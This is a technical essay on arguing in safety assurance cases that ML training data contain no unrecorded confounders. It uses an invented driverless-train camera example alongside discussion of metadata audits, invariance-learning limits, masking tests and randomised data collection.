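# Arguing that safety-critical training data has no unrecorded confounders

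## Data sufficiency, confounders and what the records hold

An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations require one. If a system includes a machine-learning component, the case also needs an argument about data. A training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on a collection of examples, so the examples partly take the place of a line-by-line specification of what the component should do. If the examples are misleading, the model can learn the wrong thing and still pass its tests.

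Training examples can mislead a system when they contain a confounder, which is roughly a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not where the system has to work. Developers can check for a particular confounder by comparing it with the labels, but only if they recorded that feature for each example. An assurance case must also argue that no harmful confounder remains, including among features that nobody recorded.

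### How an assurance case fits together

The parts of an argument have standard names, and much of the safety industry also draws them in standard shapes. The shapes come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines them. An overall claim rests on smaller claims, and those on smaller ones still, until each line of support ends in evidence such as a test report. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal, and a circle holds a reference to evidence. A parallelogram between a claim and its supporting claims contains an explanation of how the smaller claims together support the larger one. Solid arrowheads mark support.

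Hollow arrowheads link a claim to its context, justifications and assumptions. Context specifies the train, routes and list of hazards that the claim covers. A justification, drawn as an oval with the letter J, gives the reason for arguing in a certain way. An assumption, drawn as an oval with the letter A, is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that the argument needs. A reviewer can challenge any part of the drawing with a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt it.

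One example in the GSN standard has the same structure as the problem with confounders. Its strategy is to argue that the engineers have eliminated every hazard, in the context of a list of identified hazards. The example also includes the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". Evidence can show that the engineers dealt with each hazard on the list, but only the assumption supports the claim that the list is complete here. The standard states that using GSN to set out an assertion does not make it true.

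### Where the data enter

The University of York's method for assuring machine learning, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), includes GSN diagrams with blanks for the developer to fill in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. The data management stage ends in one top claim, that the data behind the model are sufficient. This claim covers the development data, the internal test data and a separate verification set whose details the developers must not see.

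This data sufficiency claim rests on two smaller claims. The first is that the data requirements are good enough, meaning that a team whose data met them could build a model that meets its safety requirements. The evidence is a written justification, which typically draws on expert review and statistical analysis. The second is that the actual data meet those requirements, and the evidence is a set of validation results. Hawkins and colleagues concede that data alone cannot guarantee safety. The claim is only that the data make a safe model possible, and it joins the main argument where a reader would ask why they should trust the training and the test results.

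AMLAS sorts data requirements under four criteria, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) had drawn from a survey of the field, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*:

- Relevance is the match between the data and the intended operating domain. A set containing only German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.
- Completeness is the way the samples spread over that domain, including whether suitable combinations of features occur.
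- Accuracy is the faithfulness of measurements and labels to what was really there.
- Balance is the distribution of samples within the set, above all the number in each class.

Ashmore and colleagues assess balance by looking at the dataset alone, and completeness by comparing the dataset with the world outside it. The criteria remain in use, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts them to systems that learn by trial and error.

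### A constructed example: the train camera

Suppose a camera on a driverless train must detect people on the track. The example is invented, including the figures and the fault below, but its setting is realistic. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes safe.trAIn, a research project that set out to build a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. No safety standard covered the development of such systems at the time. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) examines another component of the same project, a camera-based track detector, and treats inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness as especially critical.

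The developers have 10,000 images, half of them with a person on the track. They recorded the weather, time and site for each image, but not the version of the camera's firmware, the built-in software that turns the sensor's signal into a picture. Two versions were in use, and each leaves a faint trace in the image, perhaps in the way it sharpens edges or compresses dark areas. Cameras running version 2 took 90% of the images with people, and cameras running version 1 took 90% of the images without people.

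| | Firmware version 1 | Firmware version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the track | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| No person | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Now take a model that has learned nothing about people. It outputs "person" when the trace of version 2 is present and "clear" otherwise. On the whole collection it is right 9,000 times out of 10,000. A held-out test set, which the developers keep back from training, comes from the same collection and has the same split, so a random 2,000 images would give about 1,800 right answers. Then the operator puts every camera on version 1. The model outputs "clear" for every frame and misses every person. (Had the operator settled on version 2, the model would have raised an alarm at every frame and stopped the trains, and staff would have noticed the fault on the first morning.)

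*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the usual explanation for why training would produce such a model. Training supplies images and labels but no statement of what makes something a person, so the model can use any feature that predicts the label, and it tends to use the one that is easier to learn. The pure case is still an extreme, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A detector that scored 90% would probably never reach service, since Paterson and colleagues already require detection in 95% of frames in their worked example of a car that must recognise stop signs. A more likely failure is a model that recognises people well in clear views but relies on the firmware's trace for small or dim figures. It would score well above 90% but fail on those figures.

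### Which criterion fails

The train data can count as relevant, because the images come from the right railway and cameras, and both firmware versions are in real use. The data can also count as accurate, because every label is correct. By class count, the data are balanced, with 5,000 images in each class.

They fail on completeness. Ashmore and colleagues explain this criterion with almost the same case, a set of animal pictures in which background correlates with species. That set is incomplete because it doesn't have the right combinations of the two. Here, the scarce combinations are people under version 1 and empty track under version 2. The fault could also be classed as one of balance in a wider sense, since Hawkins and colleagues warn that a set with equal classes may still be biased on other features. The criteria are not sharply separated, and Ashmore and colleagues discuss a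 similar problem under relevance, in which patient identifiers happen to have distinctive values for people who already have the diagnosis.

The data is therefore incomplete, but it may still pass the completeness check. Under AMLAS, developers specify completeness against a set of "measurable dimensions" of the operating domain, and somebody has to choose those dimensions. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage, which gives up to 1,728 combinations to cover. The train developers would presumably choose weather, time and site. They could fill every combination with equal numbers of images with and without people and get clean validation results, even if version 2 had taken 90% of the images with people in each combination.

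In the stop-sign example, a confounder could enter through the camera. The images come from a different camera than the one on the vehicle, and were considered acceptable because the two cameras perform comparably and give the same resolution. That is a sensible judgement about picture quality, but it doesn't address whether some camera artefact correlates with the label.

Training data can therefore meet their requirements even when there is an unrecorded confounder. The confounder instead undermines the claim that the requirements were adequate, which rests largely on expert judgement. Ashmore and colleagues list completeness over the operating domain as an open challenge, and AMLAS does not claim to have solved it.

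### Two meanings of "confounder"

The word "confounder" comes from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, define confounding as the bias that arises when a treatment and an outcome share a common cause. For example, people who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smoking causes the disease and also leads people to carry lighters. Among non-smokers, carrying a lighter does not predict lung cancer. Investigators can remove the bias by comparing people with the same smoking status, but only if they asked about smoking.

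In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) found agreement on what confounding is but not on what a confounder is. They compared six candidate definitions and kept the one that defines a confounder as a member of some smallest set of variables that removes the bias when the analyst adjusts for the whole set. They also note that, under any of the six definitions, testing for confounding is mostly impossible without further experiments or strong assumptions, which means that more rows of the same data would not help.

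People who work on datasets are not trying to estimate the effect of a treatment, and they mean something else by "confounder". Steinmann and colleagues observe that machine-learning papers often use the word for the misleading feature itself, and recommend calling that feature a "shortcut" instead. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) still uses "confounder" in the looser sense. Its checklist for data collectors includes making sure that confounders vary across the cases in every class, and its examples of misleading cues include instruments and devices that accompany certain procedures.

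From here on, "confounder" has its dataset meaning: a variable that is linked to the label in the dataset, leaves a trace in the input, and may lose that link in service. A model gains nothing by using a variable that has no link to the label, and it cannot use one that leaves no trace in the input. Auditors measure the link as "utility" and the trace as "detectability". If the link always held, relying on it would not reduce accuracy. The definition includes "may" because whether the link will be lost is a forecast.

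Suppose that the team behind the train data filmed volunteers on the track during one campaign, just after a firmware upgrade, and took most of its footage of empty track from an older archive. The collection plan then determined both the firmware and the label, so the plan is the confounder in the strict causal sense. The firmware is not, because it did not put anyone on the track. The causal definition is still useful because using it leads investigators to examine how the data came about.

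Confounders can come from the world as well as from how the data was collected. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish sampling-induced correlations, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds, from world-induced ones, such as the water behind most waterbirds in nature. The firmware link is sampling-induced, and an ordinary software update can break it. A world-induced link may hold on most days of service and fail on an unusual one. For example, people on the track may mostly appear near stations, but someone could still walk onto the line in open country.

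### Recorded, thought of, not thought of

What developers can do about a confounder depends on their metadata, meaning whatever they recorded about each image besides its label.

Some confounders are recorded in their own field. For example, if most of the pictures of people came from two sites, anyone with the table could see this by counting, and the team could then film people elsewhere or restrict the system's use.

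Other possible confounders have been identified but have no field in the records. For example, an engineer may have mentioned camera firmware at a meeting, but nobody added a column for it. The team can still look for upgrade dates in the maintenance logs, ask the manufacturer whether the firmware versions process images differently, or film one scene with both versions. If all of that fails, the team can at least record the assumption that firmware has no link with the label, so that a reviewer can see it and object.

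The hardest case is a confounder that nobody thought of. Developers can't look for a log of it, design an experiment around it or state a specific assumption about it. They can only assume that no such confounder remains, which repeats the assumption about credible hazards.

A confounder is unrecorded if the records have no field for it, even if it has a name. If a camera technician happens to mention a confounder that nobody had thought of, the images stay the same and the model would fail in the same way.

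Whether a variable is unrecorded is also a matter of degree, because a recorded variable, called a proxy, may partly track it. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) found that image height, image width and year of collection carried the highest risk of bias in a large public set of skin-lesion images. They note that such fields can be proxies for the type of camera or the clinic. Site would likewise be a proxy for firmware version if the railway had upgraded its cameras one station at a time. If it had upgraded them in no particular order, the weather, time and site columns would not help identify the version.

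## How a metadata audit works and where it stops

Drenkow and colleagues ranked the fields in those skin-lesion records using G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). It extends an image-only method, which Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), to text and tables. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed both methods. Their examples are medical, but the same calculations would work as well for a train camera. The researchers expect the tool to become usable outside health care, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

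An auditor needs the inputs, their labels and a table with one column for each recorded attribute. For each attribute, the auditor measures utility (how strongly it is linked to the label) and detectability (how strongly it shows in the input). An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. The auditor can do this before anyone trains a model for the real task.

### Utility

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

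MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label of an image picked at random. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. If a yes-or-no label is "yes" with probability p, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits at nine to one, and zero when the answer is certain.

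Half of the train images show a person, so the label's entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the firmware version is known, the odds that an image shows a person are nine to one, either for or against, which leaves 0.47 bits. The utility of firmware is therefore 0.53 bits, which would stand out in any audit that had a firmware column. This metadata doesn't have one, so the auditor can calculate utility only for weather, time and site.

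Raw mutual information overstates the utility of any attribute with many values. A unique file number, for example, identifies every label in the collection, so its utility is 1 bit, but it doesn't help predict the label of a new image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore correct for chance according to the number of categories, and also scale the result by the entropies of the attribute and the label. Scaling doesn't change firmware's utility, because firmware and label both have an entropy of 1 bit, but published utilities are generally not in plain bits. Drenkow and colleagues warn that the magnitudes are hard to compare between datasets.

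The audit can also miss confounders in the recorded columns. Pavlak and colleagues consider each attribute separately and assume faithfulness, which means that a causal link between two variables always produces a statistical one. Suppose the crew filmed people at the north site by day and the south site by night, and filmed the empty track at the north site by night and the south site by day. Half the images at each site show a person, and so do half the images at each time of day, so both columns have zero utility, but together they determine the label. An auditor can catch this by treating each pair of columns as a single attribute, which is easy with three columns but laborious with forty, which form 780 pairs.

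### Detectability, and when to condition on the label

To measure detectability, the auditor splits the dataset into several parts (Pavlak and colleagues typically use three), trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and collects its predictions for the part left out. The auditor repeats this for each part, so that every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. The auditor then computes the mutual information between the true and predicted attributes. For images, Drenkow and colleagues use ResNet18, a fairly small standard image network.

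The label can distort this measurement. Even if the firmware left no trace, a network trained to predict its version could learn to recognise people, answer "version 2" whenever one appeared, and be right 90% of the time. The measured detectability would then be 0.53 bits. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this problem with an "invisible artifact", a yes-or-no attribute that they invented and made correlate with malignancy, without altering the skin images. Networks predicted it well above chance.

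The fix is to condition on the label, which means measuring detectability only among images that share a label. When Pavlak and colleagues did that, the confidence intervals for the invisible artifact all included zero. Drenkow and colleagues condition by training a separate network for each label value. The networks must also be scored separately. A network trained only on images with people could answer "version 2" every time, and pooling its answers with those of the network trained on empty track would reproduce the false 0.53 bits.

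The auditor should condition on the label when the label shapes the input, as a tumour changes the look of the skin or a person changes the pixels in an image. When the input leads to the label, the auditor should measure detectability without conditioning, because conditioning can create a link that isn't there in the whole population. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of predicting death from patient data, where trauma and disease are unrelated but each can kill. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease. If nobody is sure of the direction, the auditor can compute both versions. Drenkow and colleagues found only small differences between them on a set of hospital notes where the direction was unclear.

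A low detectability score applies only to the network used in the audit. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to images and found that their networks detected noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 almost perfectly, noise of 0.01 only weakly, and noise of 0.001 not at all. On tables of intensive-care data, Drenkow and colleagues found that detectability varied by model type and did not always follow the model's strength, and they suggest using several types together. For a safety argument, the auditor's network should therefore be at least as capable as the one going into service.

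### The skin-lesion audit

The main image audit used the training set of ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. Drenkow and colleagues reduced the diagnoses to malignant or benign and ran the procedure on patient attributes and image metadata.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
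| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three fields may be proxies for the camera or the clinic. Networks could detect them even though every image had first been resized and cropped to the same format, so some trace of the original format or the equipment behind it remained in the pixels. The audit needs to measure both how detectable a field is and how strongly it is linked to malignancy. Networks could detect skin colour moderately well, for example, but it had no link with malignancy in this dataset.

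Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial attribute of known utility and estimated that a utility as small as 0.05 could mean a worst-case fall of about 0.2 in AUC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the utility values.

The result is still only a ranking of possible confounders. Age has some utility, and a dermatologist would want a model to use age if it could. In the earlier audit of HAM10000, another skin dataset, Pavlak and colleagues ranked image source as the greatest concern. They left age, sex and location out of the ranking because these are clinically relevant. ICT&Health describes how image source can become linked to diagnosis. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, the other was a general practice, and they used different cameras. One of them also often put a ruler in the picture.

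Mutual information cannot distinguish legitimate links from illegitimate ones. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured it for groups of features in several datasets. In a collection of films labelled by genre, some features of surface appearance and surroundings had higher mutual information than features that bear on the genre. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which links are legitimate, and can judge only those on the list.

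### What a proxy reveals

The train audit has no firmware column, but the site column might indicate the firmware. Suppose there are two sites, north and south, and most cameras in the north are version 1 while most in the south are version 2, so site matches firmware in 80% of images. Suppose also that site has no other link to the label. Site then matches the label (south with a person, north without) in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of images. The remaining entropy is 0.83 bits, and the utility of site is about 0.17 bits.

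An auditor would notice that 3,700 of the 5,000 images with people come from the south and 1,300 from the north. If somebody then asks what differs between the two sites, the cameras are an obvious place to look, and they may discover the difference in firmware even though nobody recorded it.

But 0.17 is about a third of 0.53. The loss grows quickly as the proxy gets worse:

| Site matches firmware | Site matches label | Utility of site |
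|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 80% | 74% | 0.17 bits |
| 70% | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 60% | 58% | 0.02 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Under these assumptions, site can never have a higher utility than firmware, because it carries information about the label only through firmware. Site's utility is roughly proportional to the square of how far its match with firmware exceeds chance. At a 75% match, halfway between chance and a perfect match, site shows 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of firmware's utility. With 10,000 images, even 0.02 bits is far too large to be luck, but a score that low sits near the bottom of a ranking, where a busy team will dismiss it without investigating.

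Reweighting the data to correct a suspicious column can make things worse. Suppose the team sees the 0.17 bits for site and reweights the images so that people appear in half of the images from each site. Site now has zero utility, and the next audit finds no problem. But firmware still matches the label in 83% of the reweighted images, which is 0.35 bits. The reweighting has removed about a third of the problem, and the audit no longer gives any sign of the rest. It is better to investigate why a suspicious column predicts the label than to simply correct for it.

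Columns in real metadata are also correlated with one another. In the hospital notes, where models had to recognise stigmatising language about patients, clinical specialty had more utility than race or sex on two of the three tasks. But the obstetrics patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so specialty partly records sex and race. Drenkow and colleagues take the result to mean that models are more likely to pick up specialty than demographics, but add that performance could still be unequal between groups. In the train data, the site number could likewise reflect firmware, lighting, camera height and the local film crew's habits.

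### Coarse, wrong and missing entries

So far the columns have been accurate and complete, which is generous.

Coarse entries hide variation inside a category. If the railway recorded the region but not the site, and each region had equal numbers of cameras on the two versions, the region column would be useless. Even a firmware column could fail if it recorded only "version 2" and the problem was a difference between 2.0 and 2.1. Some coarseness comes from the audit itself. Drenkow and colleagues grouped ages into five-year bands, and in the intensive-care data they merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 members where necessary to leave enough examples for cross-validation.

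Wrong entries usually weaken a link. If a random tenth of the site entries name the other site, the utility of site drops from 0.17 to about 0.11 bits. But errors that follow a pattern can strengthen a link. For example, if one film crew never changed the default setting in its form, the "site" column would partly record which crew was working.

Missing entries are more dangerous, because auditors usually drop any image that has one. In the skin-lesion audit, Drenkow and colleagues excluded images with any missing attribute, so the scores describe only the images with complete records. Whether that matters depends on why the other records had gaps. Suppose the 4,500 images of empty track under version 1 all come from the old archive, which has no site entries. Dropping them leaves 5,000 images with people and 500 without. Even if the metadata had included a firmware column, its utility in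 the remaining images would be 0.01 bits, down from 0.53, because the audit would have discarded the images it needed to detect the confounder.

Missing site entries also help predict an image's class. In this example every image without a site entry shows empty track, so a column recording only whether the entry is blank would have a utility of 0.76 bits, more than firmware has. In their audit of 34,386 intensive-care records, Drenkow and colleagues treated missing values as attributes, and these made up a large share of the most detectable potential shortcuts. An assurance team should do the same with image metadata and report how many images it dropped from each class.

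### Two worlds with the same data

Some useful tests ignore the unreliable columns and look for the confounder in the images and labels alone, but they have a limit that better statistics will not remove.

Suppose the trace of version 2 in the train data is a slight smear along the edges of objects. In one scenario, as before, the smear comes from the firmware and matches the label 90% of the time because of how the team collected its footage. In another, every camera has always run the same firmware, and the smear comes from movement while the shutter is open. Most people on the track are walking, a tenth of them stand still, and a tenth of the empty scenes contain a running fox or a swaying branch.

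Suppose the 10,000 image files and their labels are identical in both worlds. A model that relies on the smear scores 90% in either. When the operator changes the firmware, the model misses every person in the first world. In the second world, people still move, so the model works as well as before. No procedure that takes only the images and labels can distinguish the two worlds, because it receives the same input in both. More images from the same two processes would not help.

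A camera engineer might object that no firmware smears edges in quite that way. That could well be right, and it would settle the question, but it relies on knowledge of cameras that the dataset doesn't contain. A firmware column would also settle the question, because in the second world it would hold a single value.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved a general version. They study data pooled from several environments, such as different cameras or months, after the record of which item came from which environment has gone. They call a feature invariant if it is a direct cause of the label, because its relation to the label then stays the same everywhere, and spurious otherwise. Their example has two yes-or-no features and two equally large environments:

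| | Feature 1 matches the label | Feature 2 matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| World A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| World A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| World B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| World B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either world, pooled | 75% | 85% |

Feature 1 is the safe one to rely on in world A, and feature 2 is the safe one in world B. Anyone with the environment labels can see this in the table. When the data is pooled, each combination of features and label occurs equally often in both worlds (for instance, both features match the label in 63.75% of cases). A learner given only the pooled data must therefore treat the two worlds alike and will be wrong in at least one.

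Their first theorem extends this beyond the example. For pooled data from a process of this kind, one can always construct another process that yields the same distribution but has different invariant features, including a feature that was spurious in the original. The proof assumes that the label is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. In the train example, causation runs the other way, from the person to the pixels. Lin and colleagues write that other causal structures could replace theirs. The two worlds of the smear do not depend on the direction of causation.

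Another test used coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset the label follows the digit's shape and colour is spurious; in the other, the roles are reversed. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The figures are test accuracies.

| Method | Given environment labels? | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
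| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference, which infers the environments from a first model's errors, looks like a solution in the first column of results but does far worse than ordinary training in the second. Its built-in bias suited only the first dataset, and users could not have told from either dataset whether the bias suited it.

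### What extra information would be enough

Lin and colleagues then give two conditions that an additional column must meet. Once the invariant features are known, the column must add no information about the label. And for every spurious feature, there must be some way of splitting the data by that column so that the feature's link to the label differs between the parts. They prove that their method finds the invariant features if both conditions hold, given some technical assumptions (such as a sufficiently flexible model and no redundant features), and that it can fail if either condition is not met.

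In the train example, the date of each image might be enough to expose the confounder. If firmware matched the label in 95% of the summer images and 85% of the winter ones, splitting by date would show a link whose strength varies, which is grounds for suspicion. If it matched in 90% of images in every month, at every site and in all weathers, the metadata columns could not expose it. The team cannot tell which case applies because it has no record of how the firmware varied.

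Proxies help here too, but it may take several. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, and withheld the gender column. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy on the worst test set. Adding one other annotation, from a list that included youth, blond hair and eyeglasses, left accuracy at 47.6%. Four annotations raised it to 63.5% and all seven to 67.3%, while a method that had the gender column reached 75.0%. The guarantees for the proxy-based method cover choosing among separate features and learning linear combinations of them, but not general nonlinear networks like those a train camera would use.

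Later work replaces the column with assumptions. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) look for features of the input that are independent of the label and split the data by those. In the train images, a developer could use the state of the vegetation, which shows the season and is unrelated to whether somebody is on the track. The proof assumes faithfulness, and also that every spurious feature's link to the label varies with some such independent feature. Although a developer can check that the vegetation is independent of the label, nobody can check that an unnamed confounder's link to the label varies with the vegetation.

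Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove the impossibility again for graphs, such as molecules, and then propose two assumptions to avoid it. The spurious part's link to the label must vary between environments, and one of the two parts, invariant or spurious, must consistently have the stronger link to the label. They write that this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*. That claim seems too strong given the numbers above, because feature 2 has the stronger link in both environments of both worlds, so worlds A and B each satisfy the assumptions and still produce the same data. To distinguish the worlds, their method also relies on an assistant model that has to be sensitive to the part that shifts.

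Other methods assume that the confounder is strong. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) separates typical images from exceptions without any record of the spurious feature, but it sets aside classes where that feature is not strong enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) relies on the model's predictions for the exceptions getting worse at the start of training. Its analysis derives this effect by assuming that the spurious signal initially outweighs the genuine one. A detector that recognises people correctly in clear views and relies on the firmware trace only for small, dim figures may not meet either condition.

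Missing records can be inferred, but the results may be inaccurate. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), many correction methods need labels showing which images in a representative subset contain the confounder. These labels are rarely available, and when the study inferred them by clustering, they were considerably less accurate on its other datasets than on a simple artificial one. Even a full set of environment labels may not identify every true cause. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the features shared by all invariant sets are among the direct causes of the label, so they include no spurious features but may leave out some of the direct causes.

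### What a clean audit supports

Suppose the railway had upgraded its cameras in no particular order, so that weather, time and site all had zero utility. A correctly performed audit would find no confounders, but the dataset would still contain a 0.53-bit confounder. The statement "The audit found no confounders" would be true, but it would mislead almost every reader.

An accurate statement has to name the fields, the images that remained after exclusions, and the network that measured detectability. It also needs thresholds, which the team should set before it sees the results, because G-AUDIT supplies a ranking and no pass mark. And it should say that the team examined the fields one at a time, unless it tested combinations as well. For the train camera, the claim that goes into the assurance case would read:

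> "We audited the recorded values of weather, time and site, one field at a time, on the [number] images in dataset version [number] with complete entries. No field had both utility above [threshold] and detectability above [threshold], as measured with [network]. We did not test any variable that these fields do not record, and this result does not rule out a link between such a variable and the label."

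## Tests that do not need the confounder to be named

Developers can look for a confounder without knowing what it is. They can remove the object from each image and check whether a network can still predict the label, collect new data in a way that breaks links nobody has listed, or inspect the model's behaviour for signs of a shortcut. New data can distinguish the two worlds of the smear. Tests that use only the existing images and labels would give the same result in both, so somebody still has to interpret it.

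### Removing the object

In a background-only test, the developer covers the object in every image and trains a new classifier on what remains. The classifier's score measures how well the rest of the image predicts the label.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 93,203 images from PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained some networks to recognise five conditions from whole images, and others from images with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or under a rectangle that also hid their shape. Even with the rectangle, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.74 on every condition. The lowest score was for pneumonia, on which a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60. Networks trained on whole images also did better on images without lungs than on images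 of the lungs alone.

A high score does not prove there is a confounder, because masking the lungs can leave real signs of disease visible. The heart can still be seen, and fluid in the chest can extend beyond the outline of the lungs. To find out how much a doctor could still see, Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident 75 images with the various kinds of masking. The resident found only two of the 35 cases of the conditions in the images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart. The networks were therefore probably using something other than the usual medical signs. This evidence is limited, though, because the resident also found whole images hard to read without knowing the beam direction, and a network might detect real signs that people cannot see.

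Developers can test a part of the data that should hold no signal, since a difference between groups there is harder to explain as legitimate. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, discuss blood samples analyzed by mass spectrometry for signs of ovarian cancer. In one dataset, two readings perfectly separated the cancer samples from the healthy ones, and both came from parts of the spectrum where the instrument can be very unstable. The researchers who produced the data suggested that the readings might reflect poorly understood biology. Baggerly and colleagues found this odd, because one of the readings was at a mass far below that of a single amino acid. They took the separation as a sign that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently.

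A background-only test misses any shortcut inside the covered area. Sourget and colleagues also studied Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 eye photographs for detecting glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc. Networks trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle covered it, so the background looks harmless. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in one class only, a network trained on discs alone separated the classes perfectly. Disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, so this network may well have used a shortcut inside the area that the background-only test covers.

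The test also measures the data rather than the deployed model, which may or may not use the information in the background. Developers can run that model on the covered images to find out, but its outputs may be erratic because its training images contained no black rectangles.

### Collecting the test data independently

If a second team collects data with its own sites, staff and sensors, that data is unlikely to repeat all the accidental patterns in the first collection. The developer runs the finished model on the second team's data and compares the score with the one from the held-out test set. A large drop suggests that the model relied on something specific to the first collection.

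In the chest X-ray study, networks trained on images without the lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on ChestX-ray14, a dataset collected elsewhere. Most of what they had learned from the background was therefore specific to PadChest. Scores for networks trained on whole images also dropped, to between 0.56 and 0.72, so those networks had also learned a good deal that did not transfer.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested something much closer to the firmware. They took ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, and assigned each class one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They then varied the share of images that used their class's setting. As the link between class and setting became strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same link. A developer who had only the second kind of test set would have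 concluded that the model was improving.

Links between subject and camera settings also occur naturally. Stojnić and colleagues found that in a very large set of captioned web images, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. When they trained networks on subsets where these links were stronger, the networks recognised subjects less well and the camera influenced the result more.

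A drop on independent data can have causes other than confounding. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that its creators collected purely for testing, with fewer biases than usual, and the networks of the time scored about 40–45% lower on it than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the creators should have run the networks on the region around each object, but instead used cluttered scenes containing several objects. Part of the drop therefore came from a harder task. Choosing a better network design doesn't remove the need for independent data. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), none of the designs compared was consistently robust across four chest X-ray datasets, and the failures were due mainly to the data.

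The new data must also be collected independently of the training data. Keeping the AMLAS verification set from the developers stops them from tuning the model to it, but if the same crews collected both sets with the same cameras, the verification set has the same confounders. A second team that buys its cameras from the same supplier or follows the same filming plan may also unknowingly reproduce a confounder.

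### Assigning cameras and crews at random

Random assignment is a more dependable way to break such links. The team lists the scenes to film, with and without the object, then draws lots for the camera, crew and settings for each scene. On average, every camera then films the same proportion of scenes with the object, so a camera's firmware, lens scratches, mounting height and other characteristics have no systematic link with the label. The team doesn't need to know that these factors exist.

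Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 images from 40 classes while recording their brain signals with scalp electrodes (EEG). They reported that a network could identify the class from the recording with 82.9% accuracy, where chance is 2.5%. However, each person had seen all 50 images of a class in a single block, and brain signals drift slowly over time, so a network could recognise the block instead of the image. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, found that a single millisecond of the original recordings was enough for about 93% accuracy, which suggests that the network was not using the brain's response to a picture. They then repeated the experiment on a new subject and reproduced the high accuracy with blocks, but every classifier fell to chance when the images came in random order.

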